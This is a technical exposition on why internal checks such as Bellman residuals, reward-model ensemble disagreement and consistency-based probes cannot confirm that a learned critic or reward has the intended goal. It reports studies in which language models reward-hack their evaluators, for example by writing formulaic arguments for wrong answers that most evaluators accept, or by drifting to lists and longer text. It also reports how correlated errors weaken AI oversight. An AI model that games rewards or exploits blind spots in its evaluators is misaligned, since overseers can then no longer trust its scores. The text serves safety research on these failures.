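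One reason is the cancellation seen in cells 0 and 1. Write Δ for the value error. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values from the one for the critic gives

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

If a critic is too high by 1 everywhere, the residual is 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If it is off by 1 in a random direction at each point, the average size of the residual is 1. The two critics are equally inaccurate, yet their residuals differ by a factor of 100. A critic that is too high by 100 everywhere has the same average residual size as the critic with random errors of 1.

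More generally, if C is the average size of the residual over the states and actions that the policy visits, the average size of the value error lies between C / (1 + γ) and C / (1 − γ). For an average residual of 1 at γ = 0.99, the average error is between about 0.5 and 100. It reaches the upper bound when the value function is off by a constant, and the lower bound when two states lead to each other and have errors of opposite sign.

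A constant offset does not harm behaviour, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Errors caused by missing data can harm it. In an environment with two states, s₀ and s₁, a single action and no rewards, every true value is 0. If the log contains only the step from s₀ to s₁, and γ = 0.9, a critic that gives s₀ a value of 90 and s₁ a value of 100 has a residual of 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 on the whole log. The residual is also zero for any other value of s₀ if the value of s₁ is that number divided by 0.9, so infinitely many critics have zero residual and only one of them is correct. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the policy can get from a recorded step to a state and action missing from the log. The resulting errors can differ between actions, so they can change which action looks best.

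### Three ways of training a critic

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether this matters in practice. They used five simulated robots and a fully trained policy for each, and compared three ways of learning the policy's values:

- Residual minimisation adjusts the critic to make the squared TD errors as small as possible. It can do this by changing the value of the current step or the value of the next one.
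- Fitted evaluation computes targets from a frozen copy of the critic, trains the critic towards them, then updates the copy.
- Monte Carlo estimation ignores the Bellman equation and trains the critic on the total rewards that actually followed each step.

The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so TD errors and residuals were the same. Fujimoto and colleagues computed the true values by running each policy and adding up the rewards.

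In one experiment, each critic learned from a single run of 1,000 steps that included every relevant transition. Each entry gives the average size of the residual, then that of the value error.

| Robot | Residual minimisation | Fitted evaluation | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
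| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

For HalfCheetah and Hopper, ranking the methods by residual gives the exact reverse of ranking them by value error, but for Ant the two rankings agree. Residual minimisation had the largest value error for all five robots. For Hopper, its value error was about 77 times its residual, not far from the theoretical limit of 100.

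The gap widened when the data came from noisier versions of the policy, which is closer to how engineers use recorded data. On HalfCheetah, as the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.5, residual minimisation's mean squared residual fell from 2.02 to 0.09, while its value error rose from 36% to 50% of the average true value. On Humanoid at a noise level of 0.1, residual minimisation had a mean squared residual of 0.53 and a value error of 69%, while fitted evaluation had a residual of 137.83 and a value error of 3%. Fitted evaluation had the lower value error on all 25 noisy datasets.

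Residuals were more informative for critics trained by residual minimisation and tested on fresh runs of the policy itself. Their correlations with value errors were 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the robot. On data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlations for critics trained the same way ranged from −0.46 to −0.83, so critics with lower residuals tended to be less accurate. An engineer can probably use residuals to monitor one training method on the policy's own runs. Using them to compare different methods, or with somebody else's log, is much riskier.

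### Residuals as a target for policies

Policy search adjusts a policy directly, usually to maximise its average value. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2017) built an alternative that minimises a residual instead. This residual measures how much value would be gained by taking the best action for one step and then returning to the policy.

They proved that a policy's shortfall from the best possible value is at most

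(1 / (1 − γ)) × mismatch × average residual

The mismatch compares how often the best policy visits each state with how often that state is sampled to compute the residual. It is the largest ratio between these two frequencies, so a mismatch of 5 means that the best policy visits no state more than five times as often as it is sampled. If the best policy visits a state that is never sampled, the mismatch is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

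Geist and colleagues ran the experiments on 100 randomly generated environments, each with 30 states and four actions, with γ = 0.99. They computed all gradients exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. When they weighted all states equally, lowering the residual reduced the shortfall, but maximising value directly reduced the shortfall more. During direct maximisation, the shortfall sometimes fell while the residual rose.

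They then varied the mismatch from 1 to 25, which made almost no difference to direct maximisation. Residual minimisation did as well only at a mismatch of 1, and it got worse as the mismatch grew, until it no longer improved on the initial policy. A mismatch of 1 requires sampling states in the proportions in which the best policy visits them, but the best policy is what the methods are meant to find. The reward was correct throughout, so these results measure only how well each method optimises a known goal.

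### Choosing between critics

Despite these problems, researchers use Bellman residuals to choose between trained critics, because recorded data often gives them few other ways to compare critics. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning lacks a single loss function like those that make such comparisons routine in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples.

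Randomness is the main technical obstacle. Suppose a run starts in state S and moves with equal probability to A or B. From A the run ends with a reward of 0, and from B with a reward of 10. Without discounting, the correct values are 5 for S, 0 for A and 10 for B. The correct critic has a residual of 0 everywhere, but its TD error is 5 or −5 on the first step and 0 on the second, so its mean squared TD error is 12.5. A wrong critic that scores S at 5, A at 2.5 and B at 7.5 has a TD error of 2.5 or −2.5 on every step. Its mean squared TD error is 6.25, so choosing the critic with the lower figure selects the wrong one.

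*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) gives a general formula in which the mean squared TD error equals the mean squared residual plus the average variance of the target, and that variance depends on the critic under test. Kang notes that more data does not remove the bias this variance adds. Two independent next states from the same starting point would remove it, but a log almost never contains them.

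One way to avoid the problem is to multiply each TD error by a function of the state and action, instead of squaring it, and then average the products. For a correct critic, the average is 0 whatever the function, because the random parts cancel. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the competing critics as the functions and chooses the critic whose largest average is closest to 0.

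Van der Laan and colleagues use the differences between critics instead. In the example, the wrong critic minus the correct one is 0 in S, 2.5 in A and −2.5 in B. Multiplying these differences by the wrong critic's TD errors and averaging gives 3.125, while the correct critic gets 0, so the method picks the correct critic. The full version subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference, to allow for cases where no candidate is exactly right. On the Hopper robot it often beat the method of Liu, Zhao and colleagues, and the two performed about equally on a second benchmark.

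*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) tested two selection criteria that need only recorded data, and found that such a criterion can rank the candidates in a different order from their order by true value error.

They also take the reward as given. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues compare models of an environment, they assume that the candidates differ from the real one only in how states follow one another, not in the reward. Suppose an engineer has a log from the corridor, with the coin in cell 2 and rewards from the "cell 4" rule, and must choose between the learned critic and a critic with the intended values −2, −1, 0, −1, −2. The learned critic has residuals of 0. The critic with the intended values assigns 0 to cell 2, where the logged reward implies −2, and −2 to cell 4, where it implies 0. A perfect selection method will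 therefore reject the critic with the right goal.

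## Agreement between ensemble members

The triangle inequality and Bellman tests apply to one critic at a time. An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same task, and an engineer can compare its members' scores on any input, including one with no recorded reward. With the coin in cell 2, for example, an engineer can compare five corridor critics without the coin sensor that the Bellman test needed. Disagreement shows that at least one critic is wrong, but critics that agree may all have learned the same wrong goal.

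### Building an ensemble

Comparing ensemble members is only useful if they differ. The easiest way to make them differ is to change the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built ensembles of five *reward models* this way. A reward model is a network that learns from preferences between pairs of answers. Engineers use its scores as the reward when they train a language model.

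Ensemble members can also be trained on different data. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, held back different examples from each network, which makes the networks differ more and gives each one its own test set. Coste and colleagues decided against this because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

Reward models usually start from a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues repeated this pretraining with five different seeds, so the ensemble members did not start from the same network. This takes far more compute than changing the seed only in the final stage of training.

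### Warnings and penalties

The simplest use of disagreement is to flag inputs that need attention. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a square wave, adding one training example at a time. For each new example, they drew 800 random inputs, picked the one on which the networks disagreed most, and gave the networks the correct output for it. The resulting ensemble had a lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

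Disagreement can also lower the reward. Coste and colleagues compared plain averaging with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score that any member gives, and the other subtracts a multiple λ of the variance:

penalised score = average − λ × variance

Suppose five reward models give one answer the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. If the scores are averaged, the first answer wins by 3 to 2.5. If only the lowest score counts, the second wins by 2.5 to 2. The second also wins if λ times the variance is subtracted from the average, with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 4 lowers its score to 3 − 2 = 1. But if all five models wrongly give the first answer a 7, it scores 7 under all three rules and wins.

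### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby derived an exact relation between disagreement and error. Let fᵢ be the members' scores for an input, f̄ their average and y the correct value. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The formula follows from writing fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

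If two critics give a state values of 3 and 7 and the correct value is 6, their average is 5 and the ensemble's squared error is 1. The critics' own squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of their two values, is 4. The ensemble's squared error equals the critics' average squared error minus their disagreement, or 5 − 4 = 1.

If the correct value is 10 instead, the ensemble's squared error is 25 and the average member's is 29, but the disagreement is still 4. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes that this disagreement, called the ambiguity, does not depend on the target y. An engineer can therefore measure it without labels, but it contains no information about which target is intended. The identity is exact for squared error, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) mentions a later extension to other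 measures of error.

Squared errors are never negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. High disagreement therefore always indicates error, but low disagreement sets no upper limit on it. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that low disagreement need not mean low error, and pointed out that the networks in a strongly biased ensemble agree even on inputs outside the training data.

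Five identical copies of the corridor critic that treats "coin" as "cell 4" have a disagreement of 0 in every cell. When the coin is in cell 2, each copy's errors across the five cells are −2, −2, −2, 0 and 2 against the intended values, so its mean squared error is (4 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 4) / 5 = 3.2. Averaging the copies doesn't change this. The error is 0 when measured against the correct values for "reach cell 4", but the disagreement is 0 in both cases.

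### When members learn different goals

Identical copies are the least favourable case for this check. Suppose the reward was correct but the coin never moved in training, and that four critics learned cell 4 as the goal while a fifth, trained with a different seed, learned the coin as the goal. All five agree while the coin is in cell 4. Once it moves to cell 2, the four give cell 0 a value of −4 and the fifth gives it −2. The disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.64 in cells 0, 1, 2 and 4, and 0 in cell 3.

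An engineer who tests the ensemble in this corridor would learn, without any new reward labels, that the training data left the meaning of "coin" ambiguous. Here, disagreement between ensemble members can expose goal misgeneralisation that the other two checks miss.

Disagreement between the critics does not show which one has the intended goal. Their average values from cell 0 to cell 4 are −3.6, −2.6, −1.6, −1 and −0.4, so an agent that moves toward higher averages walks past the coin. The lowest values in each cell are −4, −3, −2, −1 and −2. The highest of these is in cell 3, which satisfies neither goal.

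The same five critics could have come from a reward that a programmer wrote as "cell 4". The four that agree would then be right about the reward, and the fifth would have generalised wrongly from it but happen to have the intended goal. The disagreement would be the same as before. If the team responds by moving the coin around during training but keeps the "cell 4" reward, all five critics should learn to ignore the coin. The disagreement then falls to 0 because the fifth critic no longer has the intended goal.

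### Shared and separate errors

Real ensembles usually fall somewhere between identical copies and fully independent models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated what disagreement shows in such cases. They consider J models that score a language model's answers, and treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero, each has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then

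variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

With five members and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row sums to 1, as the ambiguity decomposition requires. The ensemble that disagrees more is more accurate because errors that members don't share cause disagreement and cancel in the average. Shared errors remain in the average without causing disagreement. Adding members therefore helps little when errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, even 100 members leave a variance 0.802 times that of a single member, and five members reduce the variance only as much as 1.19 independent members would.

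A measured disagreement of 0.16 doesn't determine σ² or ρ. It could come from five members whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, in which case the average error has a variance of 0.84. It could also come from five members with independent errors of variance 0.2, in which case the average error has a variance of 0.04.

Disagreement can also be a false alarm, because reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question, and these comparisons do not fix a zero point for the scores. One model might score two answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 11 and 12. Both score the second answer higher by 1 point, but the variance of their scores for each answer is 25. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls scores towards zero, so that taking a median or a minimum across models would make sense.

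### Why no calculation on the scores can help

One might hope that a cleverer statistic could detect shared error where disagreement fails. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let q be the true quality of an answer, e the members' errors on it, and h any function that averages zero over the answers under consideration. Replace q with q + h, and subtract h from every member's error. Each score is then

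(q + h) + (e − h) = q + e

so no score has changed. Every statistic computed from the scores alone is therefore the same in both cases, even though the true quality and the shared error are different.

The scores of the five identical corridor critics could equally be the intended values plus a shared error or the correct values with no error. The shared error averages −0.8 here, and Afrin and Shihab would treat that average as a constant offset, which does not change which cell scores highest. The rest of the error averages zero, as the proposition requires.

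The proof leaves two options. One is to measure quality from outside the ensemble, but that measurement has its own errors, which may need correcting. The other is to assume something about how errors arise. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a method from Zhao and colleagues (2026) that separates quality from shared influences on the scores if the two are related in the way its model assumes.

### Searching for high scores

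Shared error does more harm when a system searches for high scores. In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes n answers to a question and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab bound how much this overstates the chosen answer's quality, on average and apart from any constant offset:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln n)

Here v is the variance of the average error, and the bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. For the best of 32 answers and five members whose errors each have unit variance, the bound is 1.18 if the errors are independent and 2.41 if their correlation is 0.8. Searching 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises either bound by only about 41%.

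They first checked the algebra on simulated scores, using 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers. The bound held in all of them, as expected, because the simulated errors had the assumed distribution.

Afrin and Shihab then tested five real reward models from three families. An ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. As the ensemble grew from one model to four, the amount by which it overstated the quality of its top-scoring answer out of 32 fell from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The gap in quality between that answer and the best available one fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 with the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second. They used another reward model to measure quality, so any random error in that model looks like an error that all ensemble members share.

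A further test avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible ensembles of the five reward models. Using all five instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct answer chosen by 2.8 percentage points (uncertainty interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging all five models' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the test problems. For another 27%, a correct answer was available but not selected. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not reliably do better than plain averaging.

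This small test covers one task and one small language model, which was correct on only 3% of attempts. Still, if the ensemble members' errors had been mostly independent, the cautious rules would probably have shown more of an advantage.

Disagreement has also been less useful for choosing training examples than the square-wave experiment suggests. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which reward models trained on examples with high disagreement did no better than those trained on random examples. In a pilot, Afrin and Shihab used disagreement to select questions for training a language model. The gains over random selection in three runs were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, too few and too varied to establish a benefit.

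### Twenty-five reward models per task

In earlier experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues showed what shared errors look like in practice. They trained reward models for three tasks: summarising forum posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article. For each task and each of three model sizes, they fine-tuned five pretrained networks with five seeds each, producing 25 reward models.

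On test data similar to the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on answers selected for high scores. For both summarising and dialogue, two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled new summaries from a language model every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, especially when the language model was free to move far from its starting point and the reward models had different pretraining. Rising disagreement can therefore be a sign that a language model is producing outputs whose rewards are unreliable.

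Ensembles also gave better results than single reward models. In one best-of-n test on forum summaries, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the original language model. Summaries selected by an ensemble of five models with different pretraining won 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single models. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared their errors. A second judge that was not trained on that data found more cases in which further optimisation made answers worse.

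The ensemble's members all failed to penalize some of the same flaws. After reinforcement learning on the dialogue task, about half of the answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. This happened when each of three members supplied the reward alone and when the whole ensemble did. Lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in the data, so people's choices had not favoured them. Forum summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original post. Summaries from models trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because summaries that make fewer claims are less likely to contain errors.

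Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles did not prevent these habits because every member gave higher scores to answers that had them. They argue that ensembles express uncertainty well for inputs near the boundary between good and bad answers, but poorly for inputs far from the training data. Optimisation pushes answers far from that data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Overall disagreement can therefore rise while every member still scores answers with lists higher.

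### A more favourable result

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about seed ensembles. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training preferences and to measure final quality. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, and in some runs they first reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

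In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule showed reward over-optimisation, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated the rest without notably reducing quality. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and quality fell.

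Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more negative result partly to using preferences from human raters rather than from a model. The gold-model experiments are also limited as evidence about a wrong goal, because random noise reversed only some of the gold model's labels, so the labels still favoured the intended goal on average. If the gold model had consistently preferred long answers when people wanted short ones, every ensemble member would have learned that preference. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance would then have worked as designed, and the language model would still have written long answers.

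Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one model by training several internal components and merging them. When they used it to train a language model, most versions generally produced higher gold scores than ensembles of four seeds, but the scores still declined after peaking.

### Evaluators from different developers

A natural next step is to combine models from different organisations. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. They asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" about each solution, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked about as well as training with correct answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the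 reward kept rising.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators. Three were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the model being trained. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The model had found formulaic arguments for wrong answers, and most of the evaluators accepted them.

Averaging logarithms lets one very low score sharply reduce the reward. Three evaluators at 99% and one at 1% produce the same reward as four at about 31%. The collapse therefore suggests that very low scores became rare, although Rentschler and Roberts did not test a minimum or a disagreement penalty. With a single evaluator, including the correct answer in its prompt for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

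Other studies of language models also find that their errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025, discussed by Afrin and Shihab), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that their mistakes were substantially correlated, even across developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) linked similarity between models to failures when one model supervises another. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine leading models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

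Even the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails together, as Chen (2026) showed in another study that Afrin and Shihab cite. Suppose three judges rate four answers. In one case, a different pair of judges is wrong on each of the first three answers, and nobody is wrong on the fourth. In another, all three are wrong on the first answer, and each is wrong alone on a different one of the other three. In both cases, each judge is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once. But all three judges are never wrong together in the first case, and they are wrong together on a quarter of the answers in the second.

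### Ensembles of goal-conditioned critics

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that score language models' finished answers. Goal-conditioned critics may generalise differently. Researchers train ensembles of these critics, but mostly to decide what an agent should practise next.

Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, trained several critics on the same agent's experience and measured how much their values for each goal differed. The critics agreed on goals the agent could easily reach and on goals far beyond its ability, and disagreed most on goals it was just beginning to reach. Choosing those goals for practice sped up learning on most of their 18 simulated tasks.

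The critics' rewards came from a programmed success test. If the test were wrong, every critic would train on the same wrong labels. The critics would disagree while the agent was learning to satisfy the wrong test, and agree once it had succeeded. A fall in disagreement would indicate that the agent had mastered the goal it was trained on, but not whether that goal was the intended one.

*DISCOVER* (2025), which also uses disagreement to select goals, gives its six critics different starting weights and training data, but they are still expected to converge to the same value on examples that appear often enough in training. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) found that five value networks agreed more closely on goals in areas the agent had reached often in the recorded data. In both cases, disagreement measures how much data the critics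 have about a goal, so they can agree closely about a wrong goal if they have plenty of data on it.

*Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) evaluates its critic ensemble when the agent practises on a wider range of goals than it will face in the final test. The paper calls this "goal-space misspecification", but the success test itself is correct.

Disagreement may also work poorly for its usual purpose, measuring uncertainty. In the maze experiments of *Query The Agent* (2022), disagreement between Q-values was a poor measure of uncertainty, and the agent performed much worse with it than with disagreement between next-state predictions.

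*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in five networks that predict how an environment will change. The correlation between their disagreement and their prediction error was 0.678 in situations that the task policy typically visits, but only 0.027 in situations produced by random actions. These networks do not score goals, but the result suggests that disagreement between critics may not reveal a wrong goal when the coin is moved, since moving it also takes the critics away from familiar situations.

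A direct experiment would give several goal-conditioned critics a known wrong goal and record whether they disagree about it. Such experiments seem to be rare or missing. If the success test is wrong, the critics would probably agree, because they all learn from the same wrong labels. If the labels are correct but the coin never moved during training, agreement would depend on how often a change of seed leads a critic to learn a different goal.

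## Why passing every test together still leaves the goal open

The three kinds of check miss different errors. The triangle inequality test ignores rewards, the Bellman test takes the training reward as correct, and an ensemble can miss an error that all its members share. A wrong goal that passes one test can still pass the others, because all internal checks share a limitation that combining them does not remove.

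### Two teams with the same files

Suppose two teams each train an agent in the corridor, with the coin in cell 4 throughout. One team wants the agent to reach the coin. The other wants it to walk to the far end and doesn't care about the coin. Each team writes its reward correctly, as −1 per step until success. Because the coin never moves, the two rewards are equal at every step. If the teams also use the same code and random seed, they get identical critics, policies and logs.

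When someone moves the coin to cell 2, both agents walk past it to cell 4, which is what only one of the teams wanted. Any calculation on those files that warned the team that wanted the coin would also have given the other team a false alarm.

The general argument has five steps:

1. An internal check is a calculation whose only inputs are the critic, the policy, the recorded transitions and the labels used in training.
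2. If we hold these inputs fixed, the intended goal can still vary, because it isn't one of them.
3. The same calculation on the same inputs gives the same result, so the verdict does not depend on which goal the designers intended.
4. A critic that passes when its goal is the intended one therefore also passes when the designers intended something else.
5. Several checks together are just one longer calculation on the same inputs, so steps 2 to 4 apply to any combination of them.

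### Testing the premises

Step 3 needs a small correction for checks that involve chance, such as a triangle test on randomly chosen triples. Both teams have the same probability of passing such a check, so their verdicts could differ only by luck.

A critic with the wrong goal can still fail these tests. In the ensemble where four critics had learned "cell 4" and one had learned "coin", the disagreement was a useful warning. But it would have been just as large for a team that wanted cell 4.

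An engineer can easily violate step 1 without noticing. Suppose an engineer sees that the critic's value for cell 2 is −2 while the coin is there, and concludes that something is wrong. Every number came from the critic, but the conclusion also required knowing that "coin" should mean the coin's cell, and that knowledge is outside evidence. An engineer who reads the reward code and objects to the words "cell 4" also uses outside evidence, because code review can catch a wrong goal only if the reviewer knows something about the intended one.

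Step 2 is more open to dispute, because designers' intentions affect their files. A team that cares about the coin would probably move it around during training, so its log would differ from the other team's. Holding the inputs fixed removes this connection by assumption. But across many projects, critics with the right goal might pass more often than critics with a wrong one, in which case a pass would be evidence about the goal.

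### When a pass counts as evidence

Suppose 20% of critics have a wrong goal. Bayes' theorem gives the share of wrong goals among the critics that pass a test:

P(wrong | pass) = 0.2 × P(pass | wrong) / (0.2 × P(pass | wrong) + 0.8 × P(pass | right))

If 95% of both kinds pass, this is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.76) = 0.2, so a pass changes nothing. The result depends on the difference between the two pass rates:

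| Wrong goals that pass | Right goals that pass | Chance of a wrong goal after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 12% |
| 99% | 80% | 24% |

With the rates in the middle row, a failure would be more informative than a pass, since about 71% of the critics that fail have a wrong goal. Passing three such tests would lower the chance of a wrong goal to about 3.5% if their results were independent, but only to 12% if the three results always matched. With the rates in the top row, passing three independent tests would leave the chance at 20%. A correctly built quasimetric network passes the triangle test whatever its goal, so both pass rates are 100% and a pass is no evidence about the goal.

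Nobody seems to have measured these rates for critics with known wrong goals, so we can only reason about which way they might differ.

Some wrong goals should make a critic less coherent. Suppose two people label successes while the coin is in cell 2. One counts the coin's cell as success and the other counts cell 4. If the critic gives cell 3 a value of −1, the first person's labels imply a value of 0 for cell 2 and the second's imply −2, so any value the critic gives cell 2 is off by at least 1 from one of them. Retraining a success classifier partway through a project could cause a similar conflict between the old and new labels. But the resulting errors would look much like those from a random environment, so an engineer could easily blame them on chance. If both people made the same mistake, their labels would not conflict at all.

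Other wrong goals should make a critic more coherent. A critic for "reach cell 4" needs only five values, one for each cell the agent can be in. A critic for "reach the coin" needs 25, because the coin can also be in any of five cells. With limited data, the network will probably fit the five values more closely and have smaller residuals. A broken sensor that always reports success is even easier to fit, since every value is 0. In the bottom row of the table, which covers such simple proxies, a pass makes a wrong goal slightly more likely than before.

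### A consistency test for truth

The closest formal parallel comes from research on language models, which sometimes output false statements even when their internal activity contains the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract that answer without using any correct labels. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network, on pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, such as whether cats are mammals, but one answers it "Yes" and the other "No". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true, the loss for one question is

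(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left part is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, and the right part penalises this.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would meet these conditions. Averaged over five models, their probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for probes trained with correct labels. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy did not fall.

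The loss does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better result, which requires knowing the correct answers. They note that conjunctions could in principle settle this without labels, which is plausible because "A and B" can never be more probable than A.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss leaves far more open than this. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

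(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

No probe can have a lower loss, yet this one reports only whether the number of letters is even.

Their other theorem shows that any probe can be turned into any other classifier without changing the loss. The original loss favours low probabilities, so the theorem uses a corrected version in which the right-hand term is min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, its overall probability for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85, and its loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Replacing each probability with 1 minus itself gives p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.8. The overall probability for "Yes" falls to 0.15, but the loss is still 0.02. Doing this for any chosen set of questions reverses the answers to exactly those questions.

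These constructions resemble the one that finds, for any critic, a reward under which the critic's Bellman residuals are all 0. In both cases every candidate can pass the test, so a perfect score doesn't narrow down the possibilities.

### Random words and a character called Alice

The theorems establish only that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that whether training finds them depends on which features the training method favours. They tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest, then trained 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to identify the added word, with 100% accuracy.

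In another experiment, the prompts described a character called Alice who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's answer for texts about companies but performed well on other topics. An engineer who tested one of these probes only on the other topics would not have noticed the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues also got similar predictions from a method that ignores consistency and just finds the direction in which the network's internal numbers vary most. The consistency loss may therefore have contributed little to the original success.

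Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated several of these experiments on other models. With random words added to the texts, probes on Mistral-7B averaged 53% accuracy. Laurito and colleagues then grouped pairs with similar internal representations and rescaled each group separately, which removes features that both texts in a pair share, such as the added word. Accuracy rose to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on correct labels. Some of the other effects were weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and the company result did not reappear on any of three models.

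The method achieved this improvement without labels or a stricter consistency test, by assuming that the average of the two texts' representations contains nothing about which one is true. If that assumption is wrong, the rescaling could remove information about the truth along with the distraction.

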